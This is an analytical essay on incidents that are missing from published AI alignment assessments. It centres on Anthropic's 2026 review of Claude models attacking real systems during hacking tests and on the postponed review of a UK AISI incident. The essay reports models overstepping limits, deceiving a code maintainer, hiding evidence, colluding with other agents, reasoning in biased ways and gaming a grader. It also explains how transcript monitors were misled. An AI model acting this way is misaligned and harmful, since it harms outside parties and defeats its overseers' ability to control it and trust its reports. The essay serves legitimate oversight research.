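# Incidents left out of published alignment assessments, and promises to review them later

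## What is an alignment assessment, and how can an incident be missing from one?

An alignment assessment is a published examination of whether an AI model acts as its developer intends, including when nobody supervises it. The company that built the model usually writes the assessment. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's body for testing advanced AI systems, defines alignment in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) as whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects the limits people have set for it. This now matters in practice because companies give models tasks that run for hours with no person checking each step.

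Some of these assessments leave out incidents that the publisher knows about. An incident here is an event in which a model did something unintended that affected, or could have affected, real people or systems. The clearest case comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. On 9 September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents, mentioned a fifth that UK AISI had reported in August, and said it planned to assess that one too. The review appeared on 23 October.

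### Runs, transcripts and written reasoning

The incidents in that case happened during capture-the-flag exercises, which measure how well a model can hack. The model gets a fictional scenario and a simulated network, and must retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag", from another machine. The exercise doesn't prescribe a method. In an uneventful exercise, the model might list the machines it can reach, find one with a weak password, log in and read the flag. Each attempt is called a run, and its full record, the transcript, contains the model's written reasoning, its actions and the results it saw.

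Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a run in which the prompt told Claude Mythos 5, one of the company's most capable models, that it had no internet access, although a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Among a fictional company's files, the model found instructions for new developers to install a certain package from PyPI, the public registry of Python software. No such package existed. Mythos 5 wrote a malicious one under that name, tried several ways of getting the e-mail address it needed for an account, and eventually uploaded the package to the real PyPI. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its infrastructure.

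A model's chain of thought is the reasoning it writes before it acts. Early in this run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then concluded that the internet it was using was a simulation, partly because the date on the machines was 2026. Investigators rely heavily on passages like these, but the passages can mislead because a model does not always write down everything that drives its actions. In July Anthropic largely took the stated belief in a simulation at face value, but in September it wrote that it should have avoided such strong claims about what the model believed. One way to check is resampling, in which investigators restart the model from a chosen point in the transcript, often after editing what it had seen, and count how often it acts the same way.

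### Where the assessments appear

Anthropic published its first detailed alignment assessment in May 2025, with the release of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The assessment was a chapter of their system card, the document a laboratory publishes with a model to report its capabilities and safety tests. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the company looked for hidden goals, deceptive reasoning, flattery of users, willingness to sabotage safeguards and attempts to conceal dangerous abilities, among other things. Staff interviewed the model manually and with automated tools, put it in staged situations designed to elicit misbehavior, and reviewed its behavior in training and pilot use. Anthropic also hired an outside evaluator, Apollo Research, to test an early version, and published Apollo's advice not to deploy that version.

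In the chapter, Anthropic called the assessment a first-time pilot and acknowledged that it had run most of the tests on Opus 4 only and made little use of tools that examine a model's internal workings. It found concerning behaviour "along many dimensions" but no major new risk.

A year later the chapter had grown to more than seventy pages. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, it covers reports from pilot use, automated monitoring of the company's own use, a review of training data, an automated behavioural audit, outside testing by UK AISI and the firm Andon Labs, and analyses of the model's internals.

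According to the same system card, a system card covers one new model and how it changes the company's latest view of the danger, while a periodic risk report argues how much danger all the company's current models pose together, given the precautions in place. Alignment assessments serve as premises in that argument. Anthropic (2025), in a pilot report on sabotage risk, concluded that the risk from Opus 4 was very low but not negligible. One of its three supporting claims was that the model probably had no dangerous goals that persisted across interactions, and the evidence for that claim came largely from an alignment audit. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) also lists the alignment assessment as a separate claim in its sabotage chapter, and Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) sets out threats and evidence for a single model, Claude Mythos Preview. An incident missing from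 an assessment may therefore also be missing from the reasoning behind a later verdict on risk, where few readers would think to look for it.

Since 2026, alignment assessments have also appeared as separate reports on particular incidents. One is Anthropic's September assessment, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which is the review Anthropic had promised. UK AISI's own researchers studied the same events independently. Their report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), examines the most serious of them.

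### Evidence from planned tests and from incidents

A planned test starts with a question that the testers thought to ask. In one test of Opus 4, Anthropic had the model act as an assistant at a fictional company, where e-mails implied that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model attempted blackmail in 84% of runs even when the e-mails suggested that its replacement would share its values. Because testers control the scenario, they can repeat it, change a single detail, or run it on other models. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI laboratory, and found no confirmed case.

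An alignment assessment can miss problems that its designers did not think to test for. In its June 2026 system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic rated the model's behaviour in tests as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8. By September, it had acknowledged that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misalignment as severe as the incidents revealed. It had never tried a hacking exercise that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and lacked an intended solution within bounds.

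A model may also recognise a test. If it correctly states that its surroundings are simulated and then does something harmful, it is hard to know whether it would do the same in the real world. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence anyway, but they dropped OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from their reconstruction of the incident because it showed too much awareness of the simulation for them to trust the results.

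Incidents can reveal problems that a tester did not think to look for, and their consequences can be real. The incidents discussed here came out of planned tests, but those tests were of hacking skill, and what they revealed about alignment was a by-product. Incidents also lack experimental controls. When Anthropic reported its first three, it cautioned that they were not a controlled comparison between models.

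Even simple incident counts are hard to interpret. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs and found six that belonged to incidents, or about one in 23,500. At UK AISI, where the testers had deliberately switched internet access on, Anthropic counted nine runs out of 43 in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, or about one in five. Neither figure can be treated as a rate for ordinary use. The two sets of runs differed in which models took part and what access they had, and Anthropic was searching a large archive for serious breaches. But the contrast suggests why the choice of incidents matters so much. Leaving one test out of an assessment built on thousands of staged tests may make little difference, but adding a fifth incident to an assessment based on four could change its conclusions considerably.

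### Five ways to be missing

Suppose a company has a model practise booking appointments at a pretend clinic, but because of an error the model sends forty messages to a real one. The company later publishes an assessment of three other incidents. This incident might be missing for any of five reasons.

| What happened inside the company | What the company prints about the clinic |
|---|---|
| Nobody found the messages | Nothing |
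| Staff found them and judged them too minor | Nothing, or "we found no other incident of comparable severity" |
| Staff defined the report's scope so that the messages fell outside it | "This report covers tests on our own machines" |
| Staff named the incident and put off the review | "An outside tester has reported a fourth incident, which we will assess later" |
| Staff included it with less analysis, or with parts blacked out | "A fourth incident involved a real clinic. We have not studied it as closely" |

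When an assessment leaves out an incident, readers may be unable to tell whether nobody found it or staff dismissed it as trivial. If nobody found it, readers can only judge from the description of the search. Anthropic's July search missed a set of transcripts from runs that had also had internet access. Staff found them in August while assembling material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and they contained a further incident from January. No reader of the July report could have known about it. Nothing suggests that Anthropic concealed it, but the episode is a reason to read "we identified three incidents" as a statement about the search as much as about the models.

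Whether an incident is left out as too minor depends on where staff set the threshold, and they are usually judging their own company's model. The forty messages seem trivial if a receptionist deleted them, but more serious if they took up appointments that patients needed. After widening its search to roughly 481 million transcripts, Anthropic reported no other cases "of similar or worse severity". This gives readers a rough idea of the threshold, but there might be no milder cases or several hundred.

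Omissions due to scope are harder to assess, because every report has to limit what it covers. A report's coverage statement sets out which models, dates, records and incidents it includes. The pilot sabotage report left out most evidence from after Opus 4's release and treated flattery of users as a separate subject. Its evidence cut-off, the date after which new evidence was generally not considered, was 20 August 2025, about nine weeks before Anthropic finalised the text. A footnote did mention warning signs that two newer models had shown in the meantime. UK AISI's investigators covered only the worst of Mythos 5's behaviour and left out unsanctioned actions by an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

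None of this is improper in itself. It seems fair to call an incident excluded only if the publisher knew about it and left it out even though it fits the subject of the assessment. If an outside tester ran the clinic exercise, leaving it out counts as an exclusion in a report on "incidents involving our model", but not in a report on "tests on our own machines". In both cases, a reader can see what kind of event the company left out, but cannot tell from the coverage statement alone whether any such event happened.

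A company discloses more when it names an incident but postpones reviewing it, which is called a "deferred review" here. The reader learns that the event happened and that the company owes an account of it. How useful this is depends on what else is public. When Anthropic deferred its review in September, UK AISI's *Incident Report* had already described sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had said on 31 August that an in-depth analysis was under way. Readers could look up the events but not Anthropic's interpretation of them. If the clinic's tester had published nothing, readers would have had only the company's one sentence.

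Thin coverage is the easiest gap to overlook, because the incident is still counted in the total. The September assessment counts the January incident as one of four, but its main experiments concern the other three, and the view that the January incident was no more severe rests on a preliminary look. Redaction leaves a similar gap, although someone else can check the hidden text. For the pilot sabotage report, Anthropic showed every redacted passage to METR and to an internal review team, and asked both to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. Public readers still cannot see the text, but they don't have to rely on Anthropic's word alone that the redactions were reasonable.

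An incident can also move between these categories. The January incident was undiscovered in July and had only thin coverage by September. The UK AISI incident went from deferred to reviewed, and in that review Anthropic examined one transcript in depth and dealt with the other eight separately.

A report that discloses an omitted incident is more candid than one that leaves it out silently, and if readers judge the disclosure more harshly than the silence, companies have a reason to say nothing. But even when a company is entirely open about the omission, its general statements about the model's behaviour still rest only on the incidents it examined. Readers cannot tell from the admission alone whether the missing incident would have changed those statements.

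## What did Anthropic's September 2026 assessment cover, and what did it leave out?

Anthropic's assessment of 9 September covered four incidents. Anthropic had disclosed three of them on 30 July and found the fourth in August. The assessment left out one incident, which UK AISI had reported.

### The July disclosure

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own security tests for similar incidents. It stopped all its cyber tests the same day it found runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. By 24 July it had identified three incidents across six runs. On 27 July it notified Irregular, the outside company that had built the test environment, and tried to contact the three organisations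 whose systems the models had entered. It reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything.

All three incidents happened because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the internet connection open, contrary to the prompts, and because the prompts set no limits on where a model could look for the flag. A model that couldn't reach its assigned target could therefore end up attacking real systems and, at first, have some reason to think they were part of the exercise.

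In one incident, Mythos 5 published the malicious software package described earlier. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the flag on its assigned target, then came across a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one. It attacked that company in four runs and reached a database holding several hundred rows of production data, which Anthropic considered the most serious impact of the three. The third incident involved an internal research model that Anthropic expects to be about as capable as Mythos 5. Its target machine shut down automatically partway through the task. The model searched for the target, broke into an unrelated company's system, and stopped once it recognised the company was real.

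In July, Anthropic described all this as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but it withdrew that reading in September. It was also somewhat encouraged by the research model's decision to stop.

### UK AISI's incident

UK AISI published its own report on 4 August. The news outlet Axios covered it in *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), together with findings from a second independent tester.

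UK AISI had been comparing an existing simulated network with a new one, using seven models and 122 runs. On 28 July its security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. They ended every run within an hour. In the records, they found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, all from the previous few days. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, across nine runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

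In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It posed as several invented people to pressure the project's maintainer to approve the code. After someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. Mythos 5 also left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same exercise, along with accounts they could reuse. Later agents found and used them. UK AISI found no resulting real-world harm, although some actions had limited effects outside the test. It added that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented a worse outcome.

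The conditions were different from those in Anthropic's tests. UK AISI had deliberately switched on internet access so that the models could download tools, and it had not told them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the model to believe that no permitted solution existed. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote on his blog that open access combined with disabled safety filters made attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising" to him. His point about the containment is reasonable. The faulty prompts cannot fully explain the behaviour, because UK AISI saw the same kind of behaviour in runs where the model had everything it needed to solve the task as intended.

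It is less clear what the model believed. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that, in its published reasoning, the model considered whether its surroundings were real and leaned towards thinking that the code-sharing site it was using was genuine. The model still appears to have treated the developers it contacted as part of the scenario. UK AISI called its own evidence on this question mixed.

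On 31 August, Anthropic said that its analysis covered both its own July cases and UK AISI's, and that it would share more in the coming weeks. It had already identified two likely alignment problems: motivated reasoning about whether the internet was real, and a willingness to cause harm for the sake of a narrow task.

### How Anthropic studied the transcripts

Anthropic used four methods in the September assessment. Investigators first read what each model had written and done at every step. They then asked follow-up questions by cutting a transcript at a chosen point, inserting a human message as though someone had interrupted the test, and recording the model's answer. The wording affected the answers. For example, asking "What's going on?" often got a different answer than asking directly whether the model was connected to the real internet.

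The third method was resampling. When investigators followed a restarted model for several steps, another Claude model simulated the replies from the systems the restarted model tried to contact. Those replies could be unrealistic, and a restarted model might keep misbehaving partly because its earlier misbehavior was still in its context.

The fourth method, interpretability, compares a model's internal activity with its words. Anthropic used two tools, a natural language autoencoder and a "template lens". The autoencoder describes a pattern of internal activity in a plain paragraph, but its descriptions can include invented details. The lens measures how closely the pattern resembles the activity that usually comes before a particular word, and it only produces scores for single words.

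Anthropic put most trust in reading and questioning, because researchers have the most experience with them. But both methods depend on the model honestly explaining why it acted, and whether Mythos 5 did so was one of the main things in doubt. Resampling and interpretability depend less on the model's explanation and more on how the investigators set up the experiment. Language models did much of the grading, and staff could not check every grade by hand, so Anthropic was more confident in comparisons between two conditions than in any single percentage.

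### Biased reasoning

Anthropic found two forms of misalignment. It called the first biased reasoning, meaning that the models interpreted evidence selectively, in ways that justified carrying on.

The best-known figures come from the Mythos 5 incident. Anthropic showed each tool result from the run, in isolation, to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the run itself, the model clearly described the evidence as real in only three places, or about 1% of its actions. It treated the results as part of the simulation in 72% of its actions and did not address whether they were real in the other 27%.

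The gap between 79% and 1% probably overstates the bias, because the copies and the model were tested under different conditions. Investigators asked the copies a direct question, but nobody asked the model anything during the run. The model had also seen a prompt, not shown to the copies, saying there was no internet access. A model that trusts its instructions has some reason to read an odd result as part of the exercise.

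But the answers to follow-up questions support the same conclusion, and they avoid both problems because investigators questioned the model inside the original transcript. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged in about 88% of answers that its actions might affect the real world. Not much later in the run, the figure had fallen to about 15%, and it was close to zero by the time the model published the package. The model had seen far more of the real internet by then, so if it had been weighing the evidence fairly, one would expect the figure to have risen.

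Mythos 5's answers also depended on who it was told would read them. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of ordinary answers, but in 27% when investigators described the question as a private note that the operators wouldn't see. When it did, investigators asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases it withdrew the acknowledgment and insisted that everything was simulated, and in only 7% it stopped or cut back its actions.

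None of this proves that Mythos 5 was lying. Anthropic found no sign in the model's written reasoning that it knew it was being misleading. The interpretability results are weak evidence of hidden doubt. Of 234 actions in which the model explicitly called its surroundings simulated, 44 came with an autoencoder description suggesting that the surroundings were real.

The internal research model showed a milder version of the same bias. It did test whether the internet was real, but reached the wrong conclusion. During those tests, it described 31% of the evidence as real, while a separate copy shown the same evidence piece by piece described 66% as real. When investigators challenged it afterwards, it acknowledged some bias every time.

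### Recklessness

Anthropic called the second form of misalignment "recklessness", a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm. The resampling experiments are more informative about this tendency than what the models wrote.

At the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, Anthropic added evidence that the internet was real. The share of restarts in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of restarts, roughly as often as before. This suggests that its stated belief in a simulation was not why it continued. Only an explicit statement that it had reached a live machine on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route. Even then, in 22% of cases it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

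Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that the organisers had arranged for the company to take part. When investigators asked whether it had authorisation, it said yes in 75% of answers, but when they asked who had authorised it, it conceded every time that no one had. It had rarely raised the matter itself, and in replays of key moments it questioned who owned the system or whether it had permission only 1.5% of the time.

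Further evidence that the company was real had almost no effect on Opus 4.7, which still interacted with the company's system in about two-thirds of restarts. A notice on the system saying that access was not permitted cut this to about 23%, and the interaction was then mostly limited to reading pages and data. An explicit prohibition from the operator cut it to zero. This result is more hopeful than the one for Mythos 5, because an operator can easily put such a prohibition in the prompt, and none of the original prompts contained one.

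The research model's decision to stop, which Anthropic had found encouraging in July, looked less reassuring in September. Investigators restarted the model from the moment it recognised the real company and let it take up to ten more actions. It backed off in only 5.5% of attempts. It might have stopped later in the others, but Anthropic could not tell how likely that was. In another experiment, investigators told the model that it could end a broken task without penalty, and it gave up every time within four turns of losing its target. So the model would abandon the task when given that option, which the original test had not offered.

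Reminders about the limits of the task also lost their effect quickly. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when an instruction to stay within scope was the last thing it saw, but only 40% of the time when three turns of its own activity followed the instruction. Anthropic suspected that this tendency to keep going also contributed to the biased reasoning, and saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied in depth.

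### Simulations, monitoring and training

Seven runs cannot show how often a model behaves like this, so Anthropic built simulations in which an exercise could be solved only by going outside its stated limits. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as breaking into another organisation's system or deceiving a person, in 82% of 150 runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 did so in 31% of runs, and Claude Mythos 5.1, also newer, in 33%.

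The newer models appear to be better, but the percentages are hard to interpret. An automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised the rates. The models were also correct whenever they concluded that their surroundings were fake. Mythos 5 treated everything as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the rest, it accepted that the systems were real but reasoned that anyone it encountered was a bot or an actor.

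Anthropic also checked whether its monitoring would have caught the three main incidents. One of its monitors, which uses a language model to review transcripts after the fact, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. Mythos 5's written reasoning had led the monitor to treat the situation as one where nothing real was at stake. When investigators showed the monitor only actions and results, it flagged about half of the actions. Newer monitors that can block an action before it happens caught the behaviour reliably.

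Anthropic found no single root cause, but it thinks that removing some early training exercises probably contributed to the problem. These exercises rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible. Anthropic had trained one version of Mythos 5 with them and one without. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now considers removing the exercises a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained with more exercises of this kind had a median score of 2 for biased reasoning on a ten-point scale where lower is better, compared with 4 for the released model.

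### What the assessment left out

Anthropic addresses UK AISI's incident in two bracketed sentences at the end of a paragraph about how the tests were set up. It says that the post "does not cover the incident reported by UK AISI" and that Anthropic plans to assess those transcripts as well. It gives no reason for leaving them out and no date for the review.

The omission of UK AISI's case is best described as an exclusion with a deferred review, rather than an ordinary limit on scope. Anthropic had grouped the case with the four incidents in the assessment nine days earlier, and it raised the same question about how Mythos 5 judged whether its surroundings were real. The promise of a later assessment also suggests that Anthropic thought the case belonged to the subject. The assessment is introduced as a study of incidents in which Claude "gained unauthorized access to real third-party systems",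 and a narrow reading of that phrase might exclude most of UK AISI's runs, since UK AISI reported that the most serious attempts in its tests had failed. An assessment of Claude could reasonably omit the GPT-5.6 Sol run because it involved another company's model.

Anthropic did recreate some of the behaviour that UK AISI had reported in its simulated exercises, including attempts to deceive people who review code. Readers could therefore learn something about how often Claude models might behave this way in simulations, but not why Mythos 5 had done so in July.

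Anthropic's own incidents did not all receive the same treatment either, as the following comparison shows.

| Incident | Claude runs | What Anthropic did with it in September | Kind of gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 publishes a malicious package | 1 | Used all four methods and released the transcript | None of the five |
| Internal research model enters an unrelated company's system | 1 | Used all four methods | Transcript withheld |
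| Opus 4.7 attacks a company with a similar name to its target | 4 | Read, questioned and resampled, with one run studied most deeply | Thinner coverage of three runs; transcripts withheld |
| Early Opus 4.6 enters a third party's machine | 1 | Read and questioned | Thin coverage; transcript withheld |
| Mythos 5 acts against outsiders in UK AISI's tests | 9 | Copied some behaviour into a simulation | Deferred review |

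In the January incident, the early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command to quit failed because of a fault in Anthropic's test software. It tried to quit seven more times, and between those attempts it got into a third party's machine, gained administrator access and read one person's personal information. Anthropic found that the model treated the systems as part of the exercise in 87% of its reasoning passages, and that none of the passages included a question about whether it had authorisation.

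Anthropic said it had studied this incident less closely because it had found the incident only recently, and because the model was an early version of an older one with a significantly different mix of training. It was also less worried because the model had tried so often to stop. These are reasonable grounds for giving the incident lower priority, and they help readers judge how much weight to put on the preliminary view that it was no more severe than the others. Anthropic gave no comparable explanation for leaving out UK AISI's incident, even though that incident involved a recent model, the same one whose behaviour in the July incidents worried Anthropic most.

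Readers could examine only one of the seven transcripts. Anthropic had said in July that it could not yet release more without putting the affected organisations at risk. It released the transcript of the Mythos 5 run, which it found the most concerning, so it is very unlikely to have chosen that transcript to make the model look good. But outsiders could not repeat the analysis of Opus 4.7 or the research model.

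The exclusion matters most for Anthropic's conclusions about Mythos 5. Only one of the seven runs in the assessment involved that model, while UK AISI had found nine. Anthropic reported that in its four incidents Claude never coordinated with other agents or tried to conceal evidence of its actions. That may well be accurate for those four, but in the excluded incident Mythos 5 left accounts for other agents to use and edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

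On 10 September, Anthropic corrected two details in the assessment. The malicious package had been online for less than an hour, not about 90 minutes, and the research model had got into one neighbouring system, not several. Anthropic did not add a date for the missing review of UK AISI's transcripts. Some press coverage noted the gap, including eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, which reported that the review was still pending.

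## How do laboratories find and choose the incidents they publish?

Readers learn about an incident only if the company keeps a record of the run, reviews it, recognises what happened and considers it serious enough to report. The company also has to accept that reporting the incident is its responsibility, and get any permission it needs. Any of these steps can fail without anyone intending to hide anything.

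Anthropic missed the January incident near the start of this process. The incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic published the finished model's system card in February 2026. The card's alignment chapter had sections on pilot use and on a review of training data, but a hacking exercise built by an outside partner would probably not have shown up in either. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Opus 4.6 and disagreed mainly about how sensitive the alignment assessment was. METR had noticed some minor misaligned behaviour missing from the assessment and suspected that there was more. The January incident was considerably worse than anything METR described as minor, but Anthropic did not find it until August.

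### Choosing which records to search

According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, the company monitored most internal use of its models, including evaluation transcripts. On 31 August, however, Anthropic acknowledged that its monitoring had missed evaluations, and "third-party evaluations above all". It had watched some high-risk tests in real time, but had generally only run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. Both statements can be true if most third-party tests fell outside the monitored use, but a reader of the system card could easily have assumed that they were included.

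Sampling transcripts usually catches common behaviour but often misses rare events. If staff review a random 5% of transcripts, they have a 5% chance of seeing an incident that happened in a single run, and about a 19% chance of seeing at least one of the four runs in which Opus 4.7 attacked the same company.

Anthropic's July search was a response to OpenAI's disclosure that its models had attacked Hugging Face during a test called CyberGym, so Anthropic audited its own CyberGym records with particular care. Starting with the kind of test that has just gone wrong elsewhere is reasonable, but it could leave other kinds of incidents unnoticed for longer.

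For the wider search, Anthropic gathered 141,006 runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. Because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly, Anthropic relied on an agentic search, in which an AI agent decides where to look. The search did not cover the transcripts that staff later found while assembling records for METR, including the January incident.

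The incident was obvious, and a better judge of transcripts would have made no difference. Readers can't easily spot this kind of error, because a figure like 141,006 sounds thorough but doesn't show how many runs should have been included.

Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, about 3,400 times as many. These included everything from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, along with transcripts from training environments, subagents (helper models directed by a main model), and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. An automated filter selected 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) with signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

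The first stage is well suited to finding more incidents like the ones Anthropic already knew about, but less suited to finding harm that leaves no sign of internet use, such as a model damaging a system inside the company. UK AISI's runs were probably not among the 481 million transcripts. At least some of them would presumably have met the severity threshold, so Anthropic either did not search them or did not count them.

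### What the second search shows about missed incidents

Finding all four known incidents again is weaker evidence of a thorough search than it sounds. A search with a 70% chance of catching any given incident would still catch all four 24% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7).

| Chance of catching any one incident | Chance of catching all four | Average number missed for every four found |
|---|---|---|
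| 50% | 6% | 4 |
| 70% | 24% | 1.7 |
| 90% | 66% | 0.4 |
| 95% | 81% | 0.2 |

Catching four out of four rules out only catch rates below about 47%, by the usual statistical standard of rejecting an explanation if it would produce the result less than 5% of the time.

Even this calculation is too generous, because it treats the four incidents as a fair and independent sample. Anthropic already knew about all four when it designed the search, and if the search had missed one, staff would presumably have adjusted it until it didn't. All four also happened in hacking exercises from the same partner, with the same kind of mistake in the internet settings, so a search that could find one was likely to find the rest. Any incidents that are hard for both staff and Claude to recognise would be missing from both the known incidents and the search results.

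The search is evidence against there being many more incidents of this type. If there had been another twenty, even a search with only a 30% chance of catching each one would have missed them all less than one time in a thousand, provided the misses were independent. Anthropic's records probably don't contain dozens of similar break-ins, but they could easily contain one or two.

Anthropic had found all four incidents before it began its scan of roughly 481 million transcripts. Some press coverage, such as *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026), wrongly reported that finding them had required the scan.

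Reading a random sample of the remaining 472 million transcripts would not settle the question. If staff read 3,000 and found no incident, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about one in a thousand contained one, but that could still mean some 470,000 transcripts with incidents. A more useful check is to plant different kinds of artificial incidents among the transcripts and count how many the search finds. Anthropic does something related for its training runs. Its April risk update on Claude Mythos Preview includes a section on red-teaming its training monitoring, which means deliberately trying to defeat it.

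The second stage most needs this kind of test because a Claude model did the reviewing. Mythos 5's written reasoning had already misled one of Anthropic's monitors, also built on Claude. When Anthropic tried that monitor on the research model's run, the monitor flagged the incident, but it would probably have missed it if the model had not noticed the harm and written about it. Only the Opus 4.7 incident was straightforward, and there the monitor flagged about half of the model's actions during the attack.

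A monitor like this is therefore most likely to miss a model whose reasoning concludes that it is doing nothing wrong. Claude, the reviewer in the second search, did recognise the Mythos 5 incident, but the incident was already well known inside Anthropic. Claude might have missed a less well-known case with similar reasoning. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of how Anthropic tests its models, raises the related concern that when most evaluators come from the same family as the model they evaluate, their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

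### Judging severity and depth

Automated searches also give laboratories good reason to set the threshold high and concentrate on the worst cases. If Claude wrongly flagged one in every ten thousand harmless transcripts, a search of 9.2 million would leave staff with about 920 false alarms to read. That workload may be why Anthropic reported on cases "of similar or worse severity" and gave no count of milder ones.

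Anthropic's incidents rank differently depending on how severity is defined. The Opus 4.7 incident had the most serious impact, but Mythos 5's reasoning and persistence worried Anthropic more. Mythos 5's malicious package probably did limited damage, since Anthropic believes that all 15 systems that installed it belonged to security vendors that deliberately scan new software.

For an alignment assessment, what an incident shows about the model is more relevant than its impact. Suppose a model spends a day trying to blackmail a stranger, but mistypes the address and the message never arrives. The attempt has no impact, but it may be the most important run of the year as evidence about the model. UK AISI's incident was partly like this, because the attempt to plant malicious code failed. A company that selects incidents mainly by their consequences will leave out some of the most informative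 ones.

Anthropic's August review of its internal tests shows how little readers may learn about cases below the threshold. Staff ran automated monitors over recent tests of unreleased models. Anthropic reported no case of a model breaking out to reach outside resources in tests that used the company's own sandboxing tools (a sandbox is an isolated environment for running software). It did find "various" mistakes in how staff had set up the sandboxes, which models had exploited. Anthropic mentioned these in one sentence because none had led to a compromise outside the sandbox. That's a sensible way to rank security problems, but a model exploiting a gap it wasn't supposed to use is also evidence about alignment, however little damage it does.

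People can also wrongly dismiss something a monitor has caught. In the same post, Anthropic said that human reviewers had dismissed some warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, and that the environments had stayed in use longer than they should have. Those warnings were about training tasks rather than incidents, but reviewers facing a long queue of mostly false alarms could make the same mistake with an incident.

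Staff also have to decide how closely to study an incident before publishing it. Anthropic said its July analysis was limited because it wanted to disclose quickly. Its later work changed its account of what the models did, as well as its interpretation of what they believed. In July, it wrote that the Opus 4.7 runs had extracted credentials and gained access to a database. An overview in Anthropic's September assessment adds that the model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records, which is a different matter from being able to read a company's data.

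Until Anthropic analysed these incidents, it had not been closely tracking biased reasoning or measuring it across training runs. When it did, it found that its newest models showed less of it than most of the older ones. A company that publishes a short account of an incident without studying it further might never run that kind of test.

### How incidents reach system cards

Most incidents that Anthropic reports appear in system cards, usually as examples of a type of behaviour, rather than in assessments of their own. The Opus 4.8 card shows three ways evidence from actual use and training gets into a system card.

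Some incidents come from users' complaints. Anthropic lets its staff and selected outsiders try early versions of a model and collects their feedback. Pilot users of Opus 4.8 found it overconfident and too ready to argue about facts. It sometimes stopped early to ask unnecessary questions, or told the user to go to bed. It also deleted files when it was debatable whether the task required it. People tend to report what gets in their way, so this method works well for finding annoying behaviour but poorly for finding anything the user doesn't see.

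Automated monitoring of internal use catches some of the rest. In fewer than 0.01% of the outputs that Anthropic monitored, Opus 4.8 tried to get around a network filter that blocked certain websites during evaluations, and it occasionally succeeded. In one case it reasoned that it was "getting into evasion territory" but went ahead because it considered the task legitimate. In another case, an automated grader repeatedly marked the model's work as unfinished. The grader received only the last 400 kilobytes of the transcript, so the model planned to stop writing the word "failed" and to produce enough clean output to push the earlier failures out of that range.

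Anthropic also reviews transcripts from training. For Opus 4.8, it sampled several hundred thousand, had Claude Opus 4.7 summarise them, and used automated tools to score each summary for surprising or worrying behaviour. Researchers then read some of the summaries and the transcripts behind them. In roughly 0.1% of training episodes, the model speculated about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the task's purpose. This method can cover many transcripts, but if a summary omits the worrying detail, it will probably score low and a researcher will be less likely to read the transcript.

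Readers get a description of a pattern, often with a rough frequency and an example or two, rather than a list of events. A rate of "less than 0.01%" could still mean up to a thousand attempts to get past the filter if Anthropic monitored ten million outputs. Anthropic has already decided for readers whether any of those attempts deserved its own report.

Some events influence a system card without appearing in it. Anthropic's automated audit runs a model through about 2,600 simulated sessions, some of which continue from real sessions in which a model had behaved recklessly. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic added 23 scenarios that began with real sessions offering especially good opportunities to undermine the company or its safety work. The results go into average scores, and readers never learn what happened in the original sessions.

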